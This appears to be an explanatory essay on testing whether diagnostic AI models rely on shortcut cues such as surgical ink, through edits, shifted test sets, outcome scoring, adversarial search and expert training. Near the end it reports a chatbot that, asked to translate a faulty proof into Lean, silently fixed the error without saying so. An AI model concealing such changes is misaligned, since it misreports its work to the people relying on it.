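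The same approach works for text. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives AI agents pairs of questions that are identical except that one begins with a line that looks like the top of a computer program. If an agent runs an unneeded tool more often when the line is there, the line is one of the agent's cues.

A changed answer can mislead if the edit changed more than the cue. Software that smooths a mole's border may also lighten its rim, and colour is a cue too. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) recommends checking a random sample of the edits and comparing each edit with a placebo, an edit of the same kind that shouldn't affect the answer. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a similar control that DeGrave and colleagues used for the COVID-19 models. They found that swapping the markers on two X-rays affected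 the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

An unchanged answer can also mislead, because two shortcuts may together decide a case even though removing either one alone leaves the answer the same. Suppose a program adds up points and diagnoses melanoma if the total is above zero. The mole's own features count 3 points for or against melanoma. Surgical ink on the skin adds 2 points if present and subtracts 2 if absent, and so does a ruler in the photograph. A melanoma photographed with both scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Erasing either the ink or the ruler lowers the score to 3, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Erasing both lowers it to −1, and the program misses the cancer. Researchers who made one edit at a time and looked only at the diagnosis would wrongly conclude that the program doesn't rely on ink or rulers. Alavi's method avoids this mistake by measuring the change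 in the score, which drops by 4 points with either edit.

Researchers can also remove a cue inside the network, but the result depends on the layer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran a network on pairs of images with and without a cue. They then replaced the activity at the cue's location with activity from the cue-free image, one layer at a time. This undid the cue's effect on the answer when done in early layers but not in late ones, because the cue's influence had by then spread to other locations. A researcher who tried only a late layer could wrongly conclude that the cue had not affected the answer.

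Any such result applies to the kinds of cases researchers tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a feature may be necessary in one set of cases but not in another, where a different feature compensates for its loss.

Altering a cue also can't show that using it is a mistake, because a good dermatologist would change her mind too if someone edited a real sign of melanoma out of the image.

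### Break the cue's link with the truth

A shortcut fails where it is no longer correlated with the disease, so researchers can look for such a setting or create one. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) creates two by selecting test cases. In one set, the suspected cue is unrelated to the diagnosis, and in the other, the correlation is the reverse of that in the training data.

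Suppose ink appears in 95% of the melanoma photographs in the training data and 5% of the photographs of harmless moles. A program that relies only on the ink will be right 95% of the time on similar photographs, 50% of the time on photographs where ink and melanoma are unrelated, and 5% of the time where the relation is reversed. A program that ignores ink should do about equally well on all three sets of photographs.

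Testing a program on new people may not break the link between a faulty cue and the correct answer. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examined models that detect Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. The models seemed to work on people they had not been trained on, but those people were recorded at the same sites as the people in the training data. The site alone predicted the diagnosis better than the walking data did.

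Testing a program at a new hospital may not show whether it relies on a faulty cue. Oh and Jin consider patients' positions on chest X-rays. If sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can reach, a program that uses position may give the same answers as one that uses the lungs. Testing at more hospitals of the same kind can't distinguish the two programs. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would, but these hospitals have none, so researchers would have to create one by editing an X-ray or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both options require knowledge about the disease or the hospitals that the program's test scores don't provide.

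Hospitals can also differ in how they collect data. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that models may carry over to new patients but not to new measurement practices. A model that has learned to treat frequent checks as a sign of severe illness could fail at a hospital where nurses check everyone hourly.

When a model's accuracy falls at a new hospital, a shortcut is only one possible reason. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found that prediction errors grew as outside patients became less similar to those at the hospitals where the model was developed. Even a model that uses sound cues may be less accurate for patients unlike those it was developed on. Researchers should therefore compare its accuracy on similar patients at the original and new hospitals before attributing the drop to a shortcut.

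### How far each result should move the odds

These tests can reveal more than a comparison with experts' stated cues. In an invented example, a hospital thinks there is an even chance that its skin-cancer program relies on surgical ink. Of 200 such programs, 100 would rely on ink and 100 would be sound. Of the 100 that rely on ink, 90 depart from the cues dermatologists say they use. So do 70 of the sound ones, because dermatologists' accounts often omit valid cues.

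The hospital then tries its program on photographs from another hospital, with any ink edited out. This lowers the accuracy of 90 of the programs that rely on ink. It also lowers the accuracy of 15 sound ones, perhaps because the new patients or cameras differ.

| Result | Programs that rely on ink | Sound programs | Chance that the program relies on ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from stated cues | 90 | 70 | 56% |
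| Matches stated cues | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Accuracy falls without ink | 90 | 15 | 86% |
| Accuracy holds up without ink | 10 | 85 | 11% |

If a program departs from the experts' stated cues, the probability that it relies on the ink shortcut rises only from 50% to 56%, because 90 of the 160 programs that depart rely on ink. If a program's accuracy holds up without ink, the probability falls from 50% to about 11%, or 10 in 95. A program that departs from the stated cues and stays accurate without ink has about a 13% chance of relying on ink, assuming the two results are independent both among programs that rely on ink and among those that don't.

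Comparing a program's cues with the ones experts state is a weak test here because so many sound programs fail it. If dermatologists reported the valid cues accurately and only 20 of the 100 sound programs departed from them, a departure would raise the probability that a program is faulty to 82%. How much unfamiliar reasoning should worry a hospital therefore depends on how well its experts know which cues are valid, which varies by specialty.

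### Score the model against outcomes

A program can pass all of these tests and still be worse at diagnosis than a dermatologist. To compare the two, researchers need to know the correct diagnosis in each case, but they often use experts' diagnoses as a substitute.

Testing a program against expert labels can't show that it is better than the experts who supplied them. Suppose a specialist labels 100 moles and gets 90 right. A perfect program scores only 90% against her labels, because its ten corrections count as errors. A program that copies all her labels, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

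Having several people label each case partly gets round this. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) showed in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that the square root of people's average agreement is an approximate upper limit on their average accuracy, as long as one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If pairs of people agree 64% of the time, the average person is right at most about 80% of the time. A program that matches the majority's answer in 85% of cases then beats the average person, provided that when the majority is wrong, the program is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. A program trained on the same experts' labels could easily fail that condition, because it may have learned their shared mistakes. The method also compares the program with the average labeller, who may be much worse than the best one.

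An outcome such as a biopsy result avoids most of these problems. The pathologist who interprets the biopsy examines cells under a microscope, so her errors should have little to do with how the mole looked to a dermatologist. But doctors mostly biopsy moles they already suspect, as in the skin-cancer competition, so researchers may mark a program wrong for flagging a cancer that doctors overlooked. They can reduce this problem by following patients for several years or by biopsying some moles that only the program flagged.

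Doctors' judgments can also enter the data a program uses. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's ranking score was 0.62 when researchers counted all its predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The model may have been detecting that doctors were worried. The two scores cover different sets of predictions, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on the doctors' judgments. In a similar check, an updated version's scores fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

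Treatment can change the outcome used to judge a prediction. If a program correctly predicts that a patient will die without antibiotics, and a doctor gives him antibiotics in time, he survives and the prediction looks like a false alarm. To find out whether a program helps patients, a hospital would ideally have some doctors use it and others work without it, then compare how their patients fare.

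### Search for cases that make the model fail

A model can be accurate on average and still fail in rare cases, as Go programs did when they lost to a simple trick. Researchers can look for such cases by training an opponent against the model or by studying its mistakes.

Alavi's method compares cases the model gets wrong or is unsure about with its most confident correct answers. Other AI models describe both groups, and any consistent difference becomes a candidate shortcut. If the mistakes mostly lack ink and the confident successes mostly have it, the next step is to add or remove ink and see how the score changes. On standard image tests, the method worked best when it could choose from ready-made edits known to be relevant. When software had to generate the edits, the resulting models beat ordinarily trained models on five of six tests but did worse than models trained with exact edits.

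A reproducible failure proves that the model has a weakness, but not that the weakness matters in practice, since a doctor may never see a photograph altered to fool the program. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because it covers only the changes that researchers thought to try. Alavi derives a limit on how often a model will err after certain edits, but the guarantee doesn't cover shortcuts outside those edits.

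The failures can also help repair the model. *Stable but Wrong* reports that the share of answers changed by the misleading marker fell from 33.5% to about 10% after further training on correctly labelled pictures that carried the marker.

Repairs need testing too, because removing one shortcut can expose errors caused by another. If ink counted 4 points instead of 2 in the program that adds up points, a melanoma with a ruler and no ink would score 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the program would diagnose it correctly. If developers then taught the program to ignore rulers, the score would fall to −1 and the program would miss the cancer. Alavi shows that, in a simplified model, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group, although it can make particular groups worse off.

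### Teach the cue to experts

If experts make better diagnoses after learning a program's cue, the cue probably reflects something real that they had missed. The best example so far is from chess, where grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves.

A medical study could add the comparison group that the chess study lacked. It could randomly assign dermatologists to learn either the program's cue or, for the same amount of time, a plausible cue that doesn't predict cancer. Both groups would then diagnose new moles with known biopsy results. Comparing their accuracy would separate the value of the program's cue from the benefits of practice and closer attention.

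The new moles should come from a different hospital, because dermatologists can learn shortcuts too. A group taught to look for surgical ink would become more accurate on photographs from any hospital that marks suspicious moles.

A lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because the cue may be valid but too faint for people to see or too hard to teach in a few hours. Radiologists seem to need years of practice to sense an abnormal mammogram at a glance. A program could also use a valid cue that no person will learn to see, and this test would never confirm it.

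### Cues that are valid but forbidden

A hospital can't decide from these tests alone whether to let a program use a patient's ethnicity. Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 cancers if it uses ethnicity and 87 if it doesn't, with the same number of false alarms. The tests can show that the difference is real and holds at other hospitals, but the hospital still has to judge whether finding three more cancers in every 100 justifies treating patients differently by ethnicity.

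People can reasonably disagree about whether a program should use ethnicity as a cue. A patient whose cancer the program would otherwise miss has a strong interest in allowing it, even if others object that it reinforces inequities. The answer may also depend on the use, since someone who accepts ethnicity for screening could reject it for deciding who gets a kidney.

Testing still helps enforce the decision. If researchers can alter the forbidden cue, they can check whether the program uses it. If they can't, as with race in X-rays, they can at least compare the program's errors across groups. But equal error rates don't prove that the program ignores the cue, because it might use race in a way that makes the rates more equal.

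### Why a different judge can be more useful

If a program passes these tests, its unfamiliar cues may be a reason to use it alongside an expert. Suppose two judges estimate a patient's risk of cancer and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves the variance if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1), the variance remains σ² and the second judge doesn't improve accuracy. The table shows the effect for a dermatologist whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

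| Second judge's typical error | Correlation with her errors | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.0 | 10.0 points |
| 10 points | 0.9 | 9.7 points |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 8.7 points |
| 10 points | 0 | 7.1 points |
| 12 points | 0.2 | 8.5 points |

The program in the last row is less accurate than the dermatologist, but it is more useful as a second opinion than an equally accurate program that shares most of her errors. A program that relies on a shortcut may also make errors unrelated to hers, but at a new hospital those errors could be so large that averaging its estimates with hers would be less accurate than using hers alone.

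Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, argue that some differences between people and AI should be removed and others are worth studying. In their view, AI that supports clinical decisions should often track the evidence and standards that people use. That makes sense for a program that must follow a hospital's protocol, but if the program is meant to give a second opinion, removing the differences could remove its main advantage.

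People also have to combine their own opinion with the AI's sensibly. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a person and an AI that each see a set of cues, some of them shared. If the person treats the AI's advice as entirely new evidence, she counts the shared cues twice.

Their equations give the results below for an invented dermatologist who has ten equally informative cues and is right 84.1% of the time on her own. A program has five such cues, and she sees its verdict and how strongly its cues support that verdict.

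| Program's cues that are new to her | Accuracy if she treats all five as new | Accuracy if she allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| One | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| None | 82.9% | 84.1% |

When a program only repeats an expert's own cues, its agreement makes her too sure of them, and she does worse than she would alone. Cognitive alignment carries this risk because a program that uses her cues overlaps heavily with her by design. She may take its agreement as confirmation when it partly repeats her own judgment. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to supply what people lack.

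In their data, however, the larger problem was that people gave the AI too little weight. They analysed an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with advice from one of two older language models. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, although the workers gave the advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Workers advised by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. The workers and the AIs shared few cues, so few could be counted twice. The overlap may be greater between a dermatologist and a program that learned from dermatologists, but the experiment didn't test professionals.

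### Where results can be checked and where they cannot

Some results can be verified without evidence about the reasoning behind them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents took part in the work. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), they reached the result after about 88 hours, and writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Since the proof passed, the theorem is correct, whether or not a mathematician would recognise the methods the agents used to find it.

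The check covers only what the agents wrote in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI also published an ordinary written proof, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that it differs from the Lean proof (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and reaches its result by a different calculation. They argue that the Lean check doesn't establish that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

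They also gave a chatbot a faulty written proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean. It produced a valid Lean proof by correcting the mistake without saying so. A correct result can come with an incorrect account of how to reach it, much as an expert's correct diagnosis can come with the wrong list of cues. Readers can use the theorem without the written proof, but they have to check that proof separately if they want to learn from it.

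Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis within days or weeks, but checking a prediction about cancer ten years from now takes ten years, and the hospital may have replaced the program by then.

Rare failures are also hard to test for. If a program makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of finding none. Researchers would need roughly 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

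When outcomes are this late or rare, we have to rely more on evidence about the cues a program uses. A hospital that can't wait ten years can still change a cue and see what happens to the prediction, or ask whether a known feature of the disease would explain why the cue works. Cues that doctors have relied on for decades in many hospitals then have an advantage, because that experience has partly tested them. But the advantage shrinks when doctors rarely learn what happened to their patients. Those doctors have had little chance to learn which cues are valid, so copying them would do little to improve a program.

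The case for human-like reasoning is strongest where the decision depends on values, as in triage. Later events may show which of two wounded soldiers survived, but not whether the medic was right to treat the younger one first. People can therefore judge a program that makes such choices for her only by which factors it considers and how much weight it gives each. To find out whether it weighs them as she would after careful thought, researchers should vary the soldiers' ages, injuries and ranks and observe its choices, rather than rely on its own description of its priorities.
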